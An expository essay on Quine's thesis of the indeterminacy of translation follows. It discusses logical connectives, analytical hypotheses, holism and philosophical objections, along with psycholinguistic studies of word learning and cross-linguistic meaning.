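Berger compared classical logicians, who accept "p or not p" whatever p may be, with intuitionists, a school in the philosophy of mathematics that rejects this law. Intuitionists generally accept "p or not p" only when they can establish one of the two parts. When nobody has settled p, both abstain from "p" and from "not p", but the classical logician accepts "p or not p" while the intuitionist abstains from that too. The table allows either verdict, so both use "or" correctly by its standards, and a translator would pair the classical "or" with the intuitionist one. But this translation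 would turn a sentence that all classical logicians always accept into one that intuitionists do not always accept, and Quine had required translation to preserve this sort of universal acceptance.

Berger also showed that someone could accept a contradiction without departing from the table. Suppose a man abstains from "It is even" and therefore also from "It is not even". The table lets him abstain from "It is even and not even", although most people would reject it. If he does, the table also lets him assent to "It is even and not even, or it is even and not even", because he abstains from both parts. Quine's argument against the prelogical people depended on verdicts that ruled this out, but the new table allows it.

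The last example is less damaging than it looks. Berger is right that the table does not contain the rule that repeating a sentence on both sides of "or" never changes the verdict, but the linguist could add this rule and test it by asking. The man in Berger's example would fail the test, and the linguist would then have a reason not to translate the man's particle as "or".

No extra rule of this kind settles the case of the intuitionists. By asking, the linguist can find out that they abstain from some sentences of the form "p or not p", but he cannot find out whether they disagree with classical logicians about "or" or mean something different by it. Morton thought that the disagreement could be real. He distinguished denying a law from declining to accept it, and observed that intuitionists never deny this one. Their logic even proves "not not (p or not p)". They also share many inferences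 with everybody else, their ordinary talk sounds the same, and we can follow the reasoning about the foundations of mathematics that led them away from the usual view. In such a case, Morton would translate their "or" as ours and explain why they hold back.

The philosopher Paul Roth replied to Berger that Quine's defense of classical logic was pragmatic and did not rest on translation. Quine did argue that giving up a law of logic would disturb far more of our other beliefs than it was worth. Gutiérrez Ramírez answers that this is a separate argument, which gives people a reason to keep classical logic but does not show that anyone who rejects one of its laws has changed the meaning of their words. He finds the claim about meaning plausible but thinks Quine's tests fail to support it.

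The linguist may be better off translating ordinary speakers than logicians. *Sentential connectives and translation* (2011) grants Quine's assumption that meaning, so far as it bears on truth, comes down to dispositions to assent and dissent. It argues that the dispositions of most speakers of English, French, Italian and similar languages allow only one translation of their words for "and", "or" and "not". The argument depends on a conjecture about how these words behave in actual speech, so a linguist would have to check that the natives use "mu", "ket" and "dor" in the same way before applying it to them.

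## Why does translation lose its evidence beyond observation?

A linguist who can translate "Gavagai", "not" and "and" still cannot follow most of what the natives say, since people spend much of their time talking about things that are not in front of them. In 1960 Quine summed up what the linguist can establish by asking questions and recording verdicts:

1. He can translate observation sentences.
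2. He can translate truth functions.
3. He can recognize sentences that a speaker would never reject, whatever the stimulation, and sentences that a speaker would never accept. Quine called them stimulus-analytic and stimulus-contradictory.
4. He can find out whether two occasion sentences have the same stimulus meaning for one speaker, even if neither is observational.

Beyond observation sentences and truth functions, the linguist may discover that all native speakers firmly accept a certain sentence, or that one speaker always gives the same verdict on two sentences, and still be unable to translate any of these sentences into English.

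### Two sentences for one speaker

Any face that prompts a speaker to assent to "Bachelor?" also prompts him to assent to "Unmarried man?", and the same is true of dissent. The two sentences therefore have the same stimulus meaning for him, but "Bachelor" has a different stimulus meaning for a neighbor who knows different people.

Quine imagined a Martian who never learns when to call someone a bachelor. The Martian could still ask an Englishman "Bachelor?" and "Unmarried man?" in one scene after another, until the answers differed or he was satisfied that they never would. But nothing would lead him to compare these two sentences in the first place. A linguist usually gets the idea of which sentences to compare from his guesses about native words.

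Comparing two sentences for one speaker avoids several difficulties that arise between speakers. A flash that stuns the speaker silences him on both sentences, and a bystander's remark affects his answers to both. The linguist can also compare "Yes", "Uh huh" and "Quite", which people say in response to other people's words. But a hint about the words themselves can still make his answers differ. If the speaker hears that the right answer rhymes with "harried man", he may assent to "Unmarried man?" and not to "Bachelor?". Quine had no behavioral test for excluding such hints.

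Two sentences can also have the same stimulus meaning because of what the speaker has found out about the world. In another of Quine's examples, a Himalayan explorer uses "Everest" for a mountain he has seen from Tibet and "Gaurisanker" for one he has seen from Nepal. No view prompts him to assent to both. When he discovers that they are the same peak, the two sentences come to have the same stimulus meaning for him, though he has learned some geography rather than the meaning of a word. (The real Gaurisankar is a separate mountain.)

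Quine's remedy was to count two sentences as synonymous in a community only if they have the same stimulus meaning for nearly every speaker. This excludes "Everest" and "Gaurisanker" as long as few people know that both name the same mountain, and keeps "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man". It does not exclude pairs that have the same stimulus meaning because of something everybody knows.

### The linguist as his own informant

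A bilingual linguist can translate "Bachelor" by matching sentences within a single speaker, himself. If he knows Spanish as well as English, the same faces prompt him to assent to "Soltero?" and to "Bachelor?". He can check whether his responses are typical by how fluently he talks with both communities and by asking other bilinguals. He can therefore translate every occasion sentence, and no longer needs to test whether pairs of sentences match for a native speaker.

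Even a real bilingual is in the linguist's position when he translates sentences that do not depend on the occasion, except that he is questioning himself. Quine was willing to suppose that a sentence and its translation correspond to a single condition in the bilingual's nerves. But a second bilingual might have paired the sentences differently and still say the same things as the first in the same circumstances, in either language. The two would differ only when asked to translate.

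### Why standing sentences escape

Nearly everyone would say yes to "Iron is magnetic", "There have been black dogs", "2 + 2 = 4" and "No bachelor is married" whatever scene they were looking at, so these sentences all have the same uninformative stimulus meaning. By the test that matched "Bachelor" with "Unmarried man", they would all be synonymous.

A longer modulus would help to separate "There have been black dogs" from a truth of arithmetic. If a man spent a month reading convincing histories that denied there had ever been a black dog, he might change his verdict on black dogs and keep the one on arithmetic. But two sentences match under a modulus of a month when he would give the same verdict on both after any month he could possibly live through, and Quine thought nobody could predict the effects of the stranger months. The man might revise his theories so thoroughly that other people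 would say his words had changed their meanings, and then the linguist could learn nothing from his new verdicts about what the sentences meant before.

Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, describes this as a complaint that the noise level is too high. He adds that how well anyone can separate a change of meaning from a change of belief is a matter of degree. This seems fair, since a modulus of an hour would let in much more evidence than one of ten seconds, with little risk that the man's words would change meaning in that time. But an hour would not be enough for most sentences about history or the structure of matter.

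The philosophers H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson suggested that two sentences are synonymous if, on every assumption about which other sentences are true, the same experiences confirm both. Quine replied that the linguist would have to build the assumption into the question, using "if p then q" in the only sense he can test, "not (p and not q)". A man who always accepts both "There have been black dogs" and "2 + 2 = 4" will accept any sentence of this form that ends in either of them, so adding assumptions does not distinguish the two. Asking him to suppose that there had never been any dogs would distinguish them, but the linguist does not yet know how to say that.

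### Analytical hypotheses

To go further, the linguist has to guess. He cuts what he hears into short recurring parts, treats these as words, and pairs many of them with English words or phrases. Some pairings hold only in certain contexts, and he also needs rules for native constructions. Quine called these guesses analytical hypotheses. Together they form a dictionary and grammar that give an English translation of every sentence the natives could form.

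The linguist's guesses should agree with what he already knows. They should reproduce his translations of observation sentences and truth functions, turn sentences the natives accept come what may into English sentences we accept come what may, and turn pairs of sentences that match for a native into pairs that match for us.

Suppose the natives say "Gavagai sem" when a rabbit is running and "Ostu sem" when a goat is running. The linguist takes "gavagai" as "rabbit", "ostu" as "goat" and "sem" as "runs". He then finds that everybody accepts "Gavagai ostu lom" and rejects "Ostu gavagai lom", whatever he shows them. He has never heard "lom" in a sentence about a passing scene. He guesses that it means "came into the world before", and that the natives believe rabbits are older than goats. A second linguist guesses that it means "ranks above", and that the natives believe rabbits are nobler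 than goats.

The two linguists can collect more sentences with "lom". If the natives accept a sentence that the first linguist translates as "Whatever came earlier teaches whatever came later", the second can translate its verb as "rules" and read it as "Whatever ranks higher rules whatever ranks lower". New sentences may still conflict with one linguist's translations. For example, if the natives use the same verb when a woman shows a child how to weave, the second linguist would have to revise his dictionary somewhere else. Quine thought that two translators could keep making such adjustments across a whole language, and that each could end up with a complete manual that fitted everything the natives were disposed to say.

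A linguist may use his translation manual to talk with the natives for years without trouble. Quine warned against counting this as evidence for the translations that depend only on analytical hypotheses, because there "mishap is impossible". Anyone who translated "Gavagai" as "Goat" would be proved wrong when the natives dissented at the sight of a goat, but no observable scene could show that either translation of "Gavagai ostu lom" is wrong. The natives will assent to the sentence, and each linguist will think he has understood them.

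Quine allowed for an imperfect fit in some cases. Suppose the linguist translates a native sentence as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". The whole community firmly accepts the original under any stimulation, but hardly anybody accepts the English sentence. Quine allowed the linguist this "translator's license" if his dictionary and grammar would otherwise become much more complicated. But the stranger the beliefs the linguist attributes to the natives, the more he should suspect his translation.

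Some differences between peoples can be established without analytical hypotheses. Quine mentions islanders who were said to speak of pelicans as their half-brothers. Whatever English word the translator chooses, the islanders have a short occasion sentence that they accept both for half-brothers and for pelicans, and English does not. Anyone can confirm this by asking about people and birds. It is much harder to say whether the islanders believe pelicans are their kin, because the answer depends on how the translator translates the rest of what they say.

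### The argument from holism

The story of "lom" makes rival manuals imaginable, but it does not show that they must exist. In 1969 Quine gave a more general argument, which he built from two older ideas. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that the meaning of a statement is the difference its truth would make to possible experience. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had observed that when a prediction fails, the failure counts against a whole group of assumptions without showing which of them is false. The argument runs roughly as follows:

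1. The meaning of a sentence consists in what would count as evidence for its truth.
2. Theoretical sentences have evidence only together, in larger blocks of theory.
3. So a single theoretical sentence has no meaning of its own for a translation to preserve.
4. A translation of the block is therefore correct if it preserves what the block as a whole implies about experience.
5. Many different ways of translating the single sentences would do this, because the translator can make up for a change in one sentence by changing another.
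6. So when two of these translations differ over a single sentence, neither is the right one.

Quine's example of an extremely theoretical sentence in 1960 was "Neutrinos lack mass", which nobody could have compared, by itself, with an observation. Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything. From the late 1960s a detector in a South Dakota mine recorded only about a third of the neutrinos that physicists expected from the sun. The physicists might have been wrong about the sun, the detector or neutrinos. After other experiments, they concluded that neutrinos change from one kind to another on the way to Earth, which the theory allows only if at least some of them have mass.

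Quine asked who would undertake to translate "Neutrinos lack mass" into the jungle language. Anyone who tried would have to invent words or stretch old ones, and would probably explain that the natives know too little physics. Quine agreed that they do, but he denied that the sentence has a meaning independent of any language, which English happens to express and the native language doesn't.

Many philosophers dispute the first premise because they think a sentence can mean something beyond the evidence for it. Quine replied that children learn to speak from what others can also observe, so the meaning relevant to translation can only be empirical. The fifth premise has less support. Quine wrote only that such alternative translations are "to be expected", and most of the objections below challenge that expectation.

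### Two theories of rubbed glass

Quine needed a way to say when two theories have the same implications for experience. A theory cannot imply an observation sentence such as "It's snowing", because that is true on some days and false on others, but it can imply an observation categorical such as "Whenever it snows, it is cold", which is true or false once and for all. Quine had earlier used conditionals about particular times and places instead, according to *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination* (Adeel, 2015).

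Bergström, in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*, sets out Quine's 1990 definitions. An observation categorical is synthetic for a speaker if some of the stimulations that go with its first part do not go with its second. "Whenever there is a raven, it is black" is synthetic, because a speaker could have a view of a white raven. "Whenever there is a rabbit, there is an animal" is not synthetic. The empirical content of a theory for a speaker is the set of synthetic categoricals the theory implies, plus any that are synonymous with them for that speaker. Two theories are empirically equivalent for a community if they have the same empirical content for each member.

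These definitions refer to a speaker's stimulations, so the problem of receptors applies to them too. Kemp points out that if two people never share a stimulation, the same theory has a different empirical content for each of them. This does no harm in simple cases, where people only need to agree on what they see.

Consider two small theories about glass and amber. When someone rubs them with cloth, they begin to push or pull on each other.

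| | One-fluid theory | Two-fluid theory |
|---|---|---|
| What there is | One electric fluid, of which every body has a normal share | Two electric fluids, V and R, which ordinary bodies contain in equal amounts |
| Rubbed glass | has more than its share | has more V than R |
| Rubbed amber | has less than its share | has more R than V |
| Bodies in the same condition | move apart | move apart |
| Bodies in opposite conditions | move together | move together |

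Suppose the only relevant observations are of people rubbing glass or amber, and of the pieces moving apart or together, and let the modulus be long enough to include the rubbing. Both theories then imply the same observation categoricals:

- Whenever two rubbed pieces of glass hang side by side, they move apart.
- Whenever two rubbed pieces of amber hang side by side, they move apart.
- Whenever rubbed glass and rubbed amber hang side by side, they move together.

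The two theories disagree about how many electric fluids there are, but no experiment of this kind could favor one over the other. Eighteenth-century physicists argued over similar theories. A linguist who found that the natives accepted all three categoricals could not tell from that whether they believed in one fluid, two fluids or none.

Some clashes between such theories are only differences in wording. Adeel quotes a 1975 example of Quine's in which someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. Quine supposed that neither word occurs essentially in any observation sentence, so the old and new versions have the same observable consequences, even though the two contradict each other. He agreed with the man in the street that this is one theory in two wordings, because reinterpreting the two words turns one version into the other. Swapping words will not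 reconcile the fluid theories, since one of them has an extra fluid, but Quine admitted that there could always be a subtle reinterpretation that nobody ever discovers.

Suppose the natives have a physics like ours, with the words "dask" and "fenn" where we have "electron" and "molecule". One manual translates a native sentence as "Molecules contain electrons", and a rival manual translates it as "Electrons contain molecules". If the two words never occur in an observation sentence, both manuals fit everything the natives say about what they see. Any linguist would choose the manual on which the natives agree with us. Quine would approve, but he would call the choice a matter of convenience. However, a single laboratory remark could provide evidence against the rival manual, for example if the natives said "There goes a dask" whenever a thin trail appeared in a cloud chamber, as our physicists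 say of electrons.

Theories that imply the same observation categoricals need not be equally good. Bergström imagines adding to general relativity an axiom about infinite sets that plays no part in any prediction. The enlarged theory implies the same categoricals, but most scientists would think it worse because the axiom is unnecessary. Similarly, a physicist could prefer a theory with one fluid to a theory with two because it is simpler. That would give him a reason to believe in one fluid, but only a weak reason to think that the natives do, since people often hold theories that are more complicated than they need to be.

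### Is translation any worse off than physics?

Chomsky also objected that all science goes beyond its data. Physicists could explain their observations by more than one theory, but nobody concludes that there are no facts about electrons. Chomsky saw no reason to draw that conclusion about translation.

Quine replied that translation is open in a further way, because it stays open even after we settle on a theory of nature and treat everything in it as true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two translators who both accept such a theory. One decides that the natives accept it too, while the other decides that they accept an odd rival with the same observable consequences. Quine held that nothing in the shared theory, not even a complete account of the physical world, makes either translator wrong.

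George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains why Quine thought this was different from ordinary scientific doubt. For Quine, to say that a native word refers to rabbits is only to say that a translation manual pairing it with "rabbit" fits the natives' observable behavior. If two manuals fit equally well, no hidden fact could make one of them wrong.

The reply therefore depends on this view of what a translation claims. Someone who thinks that a sentence's meaning depends on something in the speaker's mind or brain will say that a complete account of nature would include it. The philosopher Robert Kirk made a related point in 1986. If matching verdicts on observation sentences are the only facts about translation, it follows directly that the translation of everything else is open, and Quine does not need rival physical theories to show it. If there are other facts, rival theories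 do not prove that translation is open.

### Can sentence structure close the gap?

Bostrom suggests that other facts might come from the words in theoretical sentences, many of which also occur in sentences closer to observation. A linguist can see what a construction does in simple sentences and expect it to do the same in others. The parts of a language furthest from observation might then have only one correct translation, because the parts in between connect them to what people observe.

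The theories of rubbed glass show how this could work. Suppose the natives describe rubbed glass with the word they use for a jar that is too full, and rubbed amber with the word they use for a jar that needs filling. This is good evidence that they think there is one fluid, although the observation categoricals do not distinguish one fluid from two. Quine could answer that a second linguist could give each word two senses, one for jars and one for rubbed objects. That linguist's dictionary would be longer for no obvious gain, and the dispute is over whether it would be wrong or just inconvenient. Quine thought that linguists follow rules of simplicity for convenience and mistake them for laws about how people speak.

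Kirk tried to prove that there is no freedom left in translation, in an argument that Bostrom details. He imagined a language, Martian, that is exactly like English except that each smallest meaningful part is backwards, so that "bird" is "drib". Emma, who is learning English, and Marcia, who is learning Martian, are alike in every way except for the sounds they make.

When the girls are about two, each knows some 200 expressions and can say things like "There it is: a bird". Kirk thought even Quine would agree that their languages at this stage can be translated in only one way, because the sentences are so few and so closely tied to what is in view. Next, the girls learn to explain new words with phrases such as "We say that … when …". Whatever Emma can say with a word learned this way, she could also say by talking about the word in her old vocabulary, so the new word adds no freedom in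 how to translate. Kirk added that it makes no difference whether the girls actually learned the word by such an explanation, since whether two languages translate uniquely depends on what they are like now. He concluded that the girls could build up the whole of English and Martian in small steps without a second translation manual ever becoming possible.

Bostrom replies that Kirk has confused explaining a word with defining it. If Emma and Marcia could define every new word using a two-year-old's vocabulary, there would be only one way to translate their languages. But Quine denied that anyone can define theoretical words in terms of observation, and in 1969 he used Carnap's failure to do so as part of his case. A teacher can tell Emma that a neutrino is a tiny particle that hardly ever hits anything. Emma has to form her own idea of what that means, and Marcia might form a different one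 without either of them noticing. According to Bostrom, the difference would matter only when their languages offered more than one way of talking about the same things.

Bostrom concedes that rival manuals might disappear if every manual had to grow out of the one that fits the girls' first 200 expressions. But he thinks this requirement is out of place, since a sentence would mean the same to someone who had learned it from a cassette or by swallowing a pill. That is reasonable as a claim about meaning, but it leaves Kirk with a weaker point that is still useful. A rival manual has to agree with the standard one about everything a small child can say and then begin to differ somewhere, and nobody has said where.

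### The missing manuals

Nobody has produced two complete manuals of the kind Quine described. He said retranslating a known language without the existing dictionaries would take as much work as translating it the first time, and he was probably right that nobody would bother. But a good example, even a partial one, would make his argument more convincing.

Bostrom rejects the examples philosophers have offered. In 1978, Gerald Massey proposed a manual that translates each native sentence as the negation of its usual translation and treats every assertion as a denial. Under this manual, a native who says "Gavagai" is denying that there is no rabbit. Bostrom compares it to a physical theory on which bodies fall upwards, with a note that "upwards" means downwards. He thinks the manual would be a real rival only if nothing in people's behavior distinguished asserting something from denying it.

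This reply relies on assent and dissent being recognizable in behavior, as all of Quine's evidence does. George doubts that Quine ever adequately explained what he meant by assent. Assent has to be observable, so it cannot be a private feeling of agreement. Quine once suggested identifying it with activity in the muscle fibers that move the body and produce speech, but George points out that this activity is hard to see without surgery. A linguist may well recognize assent in practice. But if he does so by judging what the native is thinking, he is using more evidence than Quine allowed, which would help those who think that translation has a right answer.

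A better candidate comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who described two theories of space with the same observable consequences. In one, space is infinite, while in the other it is finite and everything shrinks as it approaches the edge, so no traveler could ever reach it. Bostrom objects that words like "size" and "shrink" also occur in talk about sweaters and puddles, and that a translator who translated one theory as the other would have to translate this talk consistently as well. No one has shown that this is possible.

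Bostrom concludes that translation is "at worst" indeterminate to "a modest degree". He measures the degree in two ways. The first is whether only the most theoretical sentences have conflicting translations, or ordinary standing sentences do too. The second is how much we would have to change our idea of meaning to remove the conflict. If it were enough to recognize that a few words are ambiguous, we could go on talking about meanings much as before. Quine wanted a much bigger change, in which a sentence has a translation only relative to a whole translation manual.

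Bostrom offers this as an opinion, and the lack of rival manuals does not prove it. But it fits the examples better than the view that everything beyond observation is equally indeterminate. "There have been black dogs" is a standing sentence, but it is closely connected to "That's a black dog", which a linguist can test in front of a dog. A translation that lost the connection would soon run into trouble with truth functions and with what the natives say after seeing their first black dog. "Neutrinos lack mass" has no such close connection to a sentence he can test. He has to translate a great deal of physics before he can translate it at all, and each sentence he adds gives him another chance to compensate for an odd choice elsewhere.

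## Do real speakers and learners bear out the division?

Quine drew the line between "Gavagai" and "Neutrinos lack mass" by imagining informants. Psychologists and linguists have since studied how real people guess words from scenes, name what they see and smell, and use words in writing. These studies can show whether people run short of evidence where Quine expected them to. But most of them deal with single words rather than whole sentences, and no experiment on speakers could show that a question of translation has no answer.

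### Guessing words from silent film

Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998), in *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, filmed four mothers playing at home with toddlers aged 18 to 24 months, and picked the 24 nouns and 24 verbs that the mothers used most. They removed the sound, put a beep wherever a mother had said the chosen word, and showed the films to 84 students. Each word had six beeps, with about half a minute of film before the first one. The students knew whether each word was a noun or a verb, and wrote down a guess after every beep and a final guess at the end.

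The students' final guesses were right 45 percent of the time for nouns and 15 percent of the time for verbs. The most popular final guess was correct for 15 of the 24 nouns but only 6 of the verbs. Every noun was guessed correctly by at least one student, but nobody got "think", "know", "like", "love" or "say". Seeing more scenes helped with many of the nouns. After the first beep for "nose", the most popular guess was "elephant", but by the end 19 of the 28 students who saw those clips had written "nose".

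When guessing verbs, the students often moved toward a word that fitted almost any scene. "Look" made up 15 percent of the wrong final guesses, and its share grew as the scenes went by, because someone in a film of a mother and child is nearly always looking at something. Quine's linguist would avoid this mistake by asking whether the native word for "look" applied to a sleeping man and being told no, whereas the students never saw anyone reject a word.

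Gillette and colleagues asked another 60 students to rate how easily each word called up a mental image. The ratings predicted which words the viewers had guessed, and once they were taken into account, it made no difference whether a word was a noun or a verb. "Push" and "throw" were easier than "want", and "drum" was easier than "music". Snedeker and Gleitman (2004), in *Why It Is Hard to Label Our Concepts*, call this a tautology, since only observable things can be learned from observation. It is a little more than that, because the raters had not seen the films. Snedeker and Gleitman list "bachelor" with "think" and "idea" among the words that seem to lack stable signs in the scene.

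These results fit Quine's scale from "Red" to "Bachelor", but the failures are more informative than the successes, because the students already spoke English, knew how mothers play with toddlers, and only had to pick a word they had used since childhood. Snedeker and Gleitman note that Quine's linguist is much worse off, since the natives may think differently as well as speak differently. If an English speaker could not guess "think" from the scene, the linguist is unlikely to find a native word for it that way.

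The successes show less, because a student who wrote "elephant" had matched a word to a scene, and he would have seen the same scene if the mother had been talking about elephant stages. Psychologists have found that young children tend to take a new word as the name of a whole object, which helps explain why everyone settles on "elephant". Quine never doubted that they would, but he did doubt that their verdicts show what the word refers to inside longer sentences.

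The students also identified fewer verbs when the clips were shorter. They identified 15 percent in the first experiment, but only 8 percent in a later part of the paper, where the clips averaged about 20 seconds. The comparison is rough, because the shorter clips were also grainier and the verbs were not all the same. But it agrees with what Quine said about the modulus, since a longer stretch of time includes more of what prompted the remark.

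### How often is one scene enough?

Quine supposed that a linguist who heard "Gavagai" once would soon settle on "Rabbit". Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011), in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, measured how often a single scene is enough to identify a word. They cut 288 silent clips, each 40 seconds long, from films of parents with children aged 12 to 15 months, and asked 37 adults to guess the missing words. Only 7 percent of the clips were helpful, meaning that at least half the viewers guessed correctly, while for 90 percent fewer than a third did. All the helpful clips were for nouns that name whole objects, such as "bag", "ball" and "horse", and even for these nouns only about one clip in six was helpful.

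In a second experiment, 64 adults tried to work out the meanings of nonsense words such as "mipen" from five clips per word, mixed with clips for other words. Some groups saw one helpful clip per word, and others saw none. When the helpful clip came first, 37 percent of final answers were right, compared with only 10 percent when it came last, although the viewers had seen the same five scenes. Medina and colleagues concluded that people form one guess, keep it while it remains plausible, and do not store the alternatives. A false first guess then makes the right meaning harder to learn. In a third experiment, 47 percent of viewers who had a break of one to three days before the helpful clip recognized the word from it, compared with 22 percent of those who had no break.

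Johnson and Suanda adapted the task to ask whether children might still learn something, slowly, from the many unhelpful uses of a word.

Two linguists could therefore hear the same remarks in a different order and translate the same word differently. If one has "Ball" where the other has "Shoe", they can settle the disagreement by showing a native a ball. Quine's indeterminacy requires translations that differ but would both pass every such test.

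### What a field linguist does about it

A field linguist can set up his own scenes, so he need not wait for the helpful 7 percent, as he would if he relied on parents at play, who are not trying to make their words easy to guess. Kenneth Pike began his filmed demonstration with things he could hold up, whose names are the kind of noun that the students found easiest. He then acted out events to elicit the easiest kind of verb. It is hard to see how he could have elicited the word for "know" in either way.

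The Javanese speaker afterwards went over Pike's glosses with him in English. For "leaf" or "stick", this was only a quicker way to learn what further questions in Javanese would have shown. For a sentence about souls or electrons, Pike would learn from the speaker's corrections how that bilingual pairs Javanese with English, and Quine thought that another bilingual might pair such sentences differently while speaking both languages just as well.

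Fieldwork also runs into difficulties that the experiments would not lead us to expect. A person's hands are as easy to see as leaves, yet Daniel Everett could not elicit Pirahã words for "left hand" and "right hand", because its speakers give directions by the land. He overheard a remark that corrected him, but understood it only because he had already learned much of the language. So a sentence can be highly observational for the linguist and still have no short counterpart in the native language. The linguist might still describe a hand by its position relative to the river, but he would have to change the description whenever the speaker turned round.

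### What the rest of the sentence adds

If the scene reveals so little about "think", people must learn the word from something else. To test several kinds of help with verbs, Gillette and colleagues took 24 common verbs from films of other mothers and gave six groups of 20 students different information about the same uses of each verb. Some students saw the silent clips. Others saw a list of the nouns in each of the mother's sentences, or the sentence with its nouns and verbs turned into nonsense. In an example from Snedeker and Gleitman, who later used the same method, "Did you play with the elephant?" becomes "Did er PILK with the ramermok?"

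| What the students had | Verbs identified |
|---|---|
| Silent clips | 8% |
| Nouns from the sentence | 17% |
| Clips and nouns | 29% |
| Sentence frame with nonsense words | 52% |
| Frame with the real nouns | 75% |
| Frame, real nouns and clips | 90% |

The frames worked best for the verbs that the students had failed to identify from scenes. From frames alone, the students identified verbs for mental states and perception, such as "think", "want" and "see", 90 percent of the time, and the other verbs 40 percent of the time. Snedeker and Gleitman, who used longer clips, found a smaller gap between scenes and frames, with 18 percent of verbs identified from scenes and 38 percent from frames. Scenes were most useful for action verbs, of which the students identified 27 percent, and frames were most useful for the rest.

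These results seem to favor Quine's critics. Nick Bostrom had suggested that words far from observation might have only one good translation, because they occur in the same constructions as words closer to observation. English works this way to some extent. People can say "I see that the cheese is in the refrigerator" and "I think that the cheese is in the refrigerator", but not "I go that the cheese is in the refrigerator". Someone who has learned to use "see" therefore has a clue to what "think" means.

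But the students could rely on familiar function words and endings, because the experimenters had left "did", "with", "the", "that" and endings such as "-ed" unchanged. Quine's linguist has no such help at first. He has to guess which native particle introduces a reported thought, and this guess is one of his analytical hypotheses. He can use the frames as evidence about "think" only after making that guess, and a rival linguist who had guessed differently would interpret the same frames differently.

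Frames also narrow the choice less than one might infer from the 90 percent figure. They show how many participants a verb involves and whether it takes a clause, but not which action or attitude it describes. As Gillette and colleagues put it, there is no "hot syntax" or "cold syntax" to tell "freeze" from "burn". The students could infer "think" from the frame because they were choosing among the few clause-taking verbs that mothers often say to toddlers. A linguist working with adults would also have to consider "suspect", "hope", "dream" and "have heard from the ancestors".

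### Do people agree about what they see and smell?

The students were learning words, but Quine defined observationality by how far people who already share a language agree about the scene in front of them. *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages* (Majid, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) comes close to measuring this agreement. Field linguists presented the same materials to 313 speakers of 20 languages, three of them sign languages, and asked questions such as "What color is this?" The materials included 80 color chips, 20 shapes, 20 sounds, 10 textures, five tastes and a booklet of scratch-and-sniff smells. The researchers did not play the sounds to the signers.

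They scored agreement on each item with an index borrowed from ecology, where it measures the diversity of species:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of descriptions that speakers of a language gave of the item, and nᵢ is the number of times they gave description *i*. D is the chance that two descriptions drawn at random will be the same. If seven out of ten speakers call a chip "green" and three call it "blue", D is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or about 0.53. D is 1 if everyone uses the same word and 0 if no two people do.

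English speakers agreed well about colors, shapes and sounds, and poorly about textures, tastes and smells. Western writers since Aristotle have usually ranked the senses in much this way, but the other languages did not follow that ranking, and the 20 languages had 13 different orders. Speakers of Farsi and Lao agreed completely about the names of the tastes, while users of British Sign Language struggled with them. Speakers of Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, struggled with color. Speakers of Umpila, in Australia, agreed best about smells and worst about shapes, the reverse of Malay speakers. Over the whole sample, agreement was highest for color and taste and lowest for smell.

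Some of the differences correlated with how people live. Communities that make patterned pottery averaged 0.51 on shapes, and others averaged 0.20. Umpila, the only hunter-gatherer community in the sample, scored 0.31 on smells, and the others averaged 0.10. Majid and colleagues warn that with so few communities of each type they cannot say which customs matter.

Quine treated "Red" as the clearest case of an observation sentence, and perhaps it is one for English speakers. But he also held that whether a sentence is observational depends on the community that uses it, and these results support him, possibly more strongly than he expected. A linguist therefore cannot list a community's observation sentences before studying its speakers. If he works with Umpila speakers, he may find that their remarks about smells are among the first he can predict, and that no short English sentence translates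 them.

A mismatch of this sort need not prevent translation. Some languages have separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, and their speakers can translate the English "Blue" by joining their sentences for the two shades with "or", a word the linguist can identify from verdicts alone. This works for color because both languages have many color sentences on which their speakers agree. But English speakers have few such sentences about smells to join.

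The index may also make people seem to disagree more than they do. Majid and colleagues recorded the descriptions speakers volunteered, whereas Quine wanted speakers to assent to or dissent from a sentence put to them. One person may say "smoke" and another "burnt wood", though each might have accepted the other's description. Quine saw this problem with merely listening to speakers. To measure observationality as he defined it, the researchers would have had to ask every speaker about the same descriptions. People would presumably agree more often on that test, and the order of the senses might change.

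### Why do number words match better than "dog"?

The hardest result to fit into Quine's picture comes from written language. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages and found the closest matches among words for numbers, times and family relations. Words for animals, plants, tools and common actions matched much less well, and concrete words matched no better than abstract ones. If observation is what makes translation firm, words like "dog" should match better across languages than words like "aunt".

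Thompson and colleagues used a program that gives every word in each language's Wikipedia a position based on the words that occur near it. To compare a word with its translation, they found the word's 100 nearest neighbors in its own language and checked whether the translations of those neighbors were at similar distances from the word's translation. They repeated this in the opposite direction and averaged the two correlations to get a score. For example, "colorful", "love" and "delicate" are close neighbors of "beautiful" in English, but their French translations are further from "beau", which lowers the score.

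"Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "feather" 0.12. The best-matched words, such as those for numbers, days and close relatives, scored between 0.49 and 0.84. Comparing English with itself across two collections of text gave an average of only 0.53, so 0.37 for "dog" is fairly good. The scores track translation to some extent, since they correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar Dutch and English words were in meaning.

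The scores compare the words that tend to appear around each word, not what prompts people to say it. Two peoples could agree on which animals are dogs and still write about dogs differently, because one hunts with them and the other keeps them as pets. Thompson and colleagues found that words for animals and food matched better between societies that make their living in similar ways. They acknowledge that their method captures people's direct experience of dogs only as far as it shows in what those people write.

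By contrast, nobody can recognize an aunt by looking, so the kinship word "Aunt" resembles "Bachelor", and two speakers will agree on it only if they know the same families. But Quine also said that children learn "Bachelor" through its links with other sentences, and that these links are fairly standard across a community. The high scores for kinship words show that such links can be fairly standard across languages as well, which goes beyond anything Quine said. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, likewise found that languages vary less within a domain of meaning than across their vocabularies as a whole.

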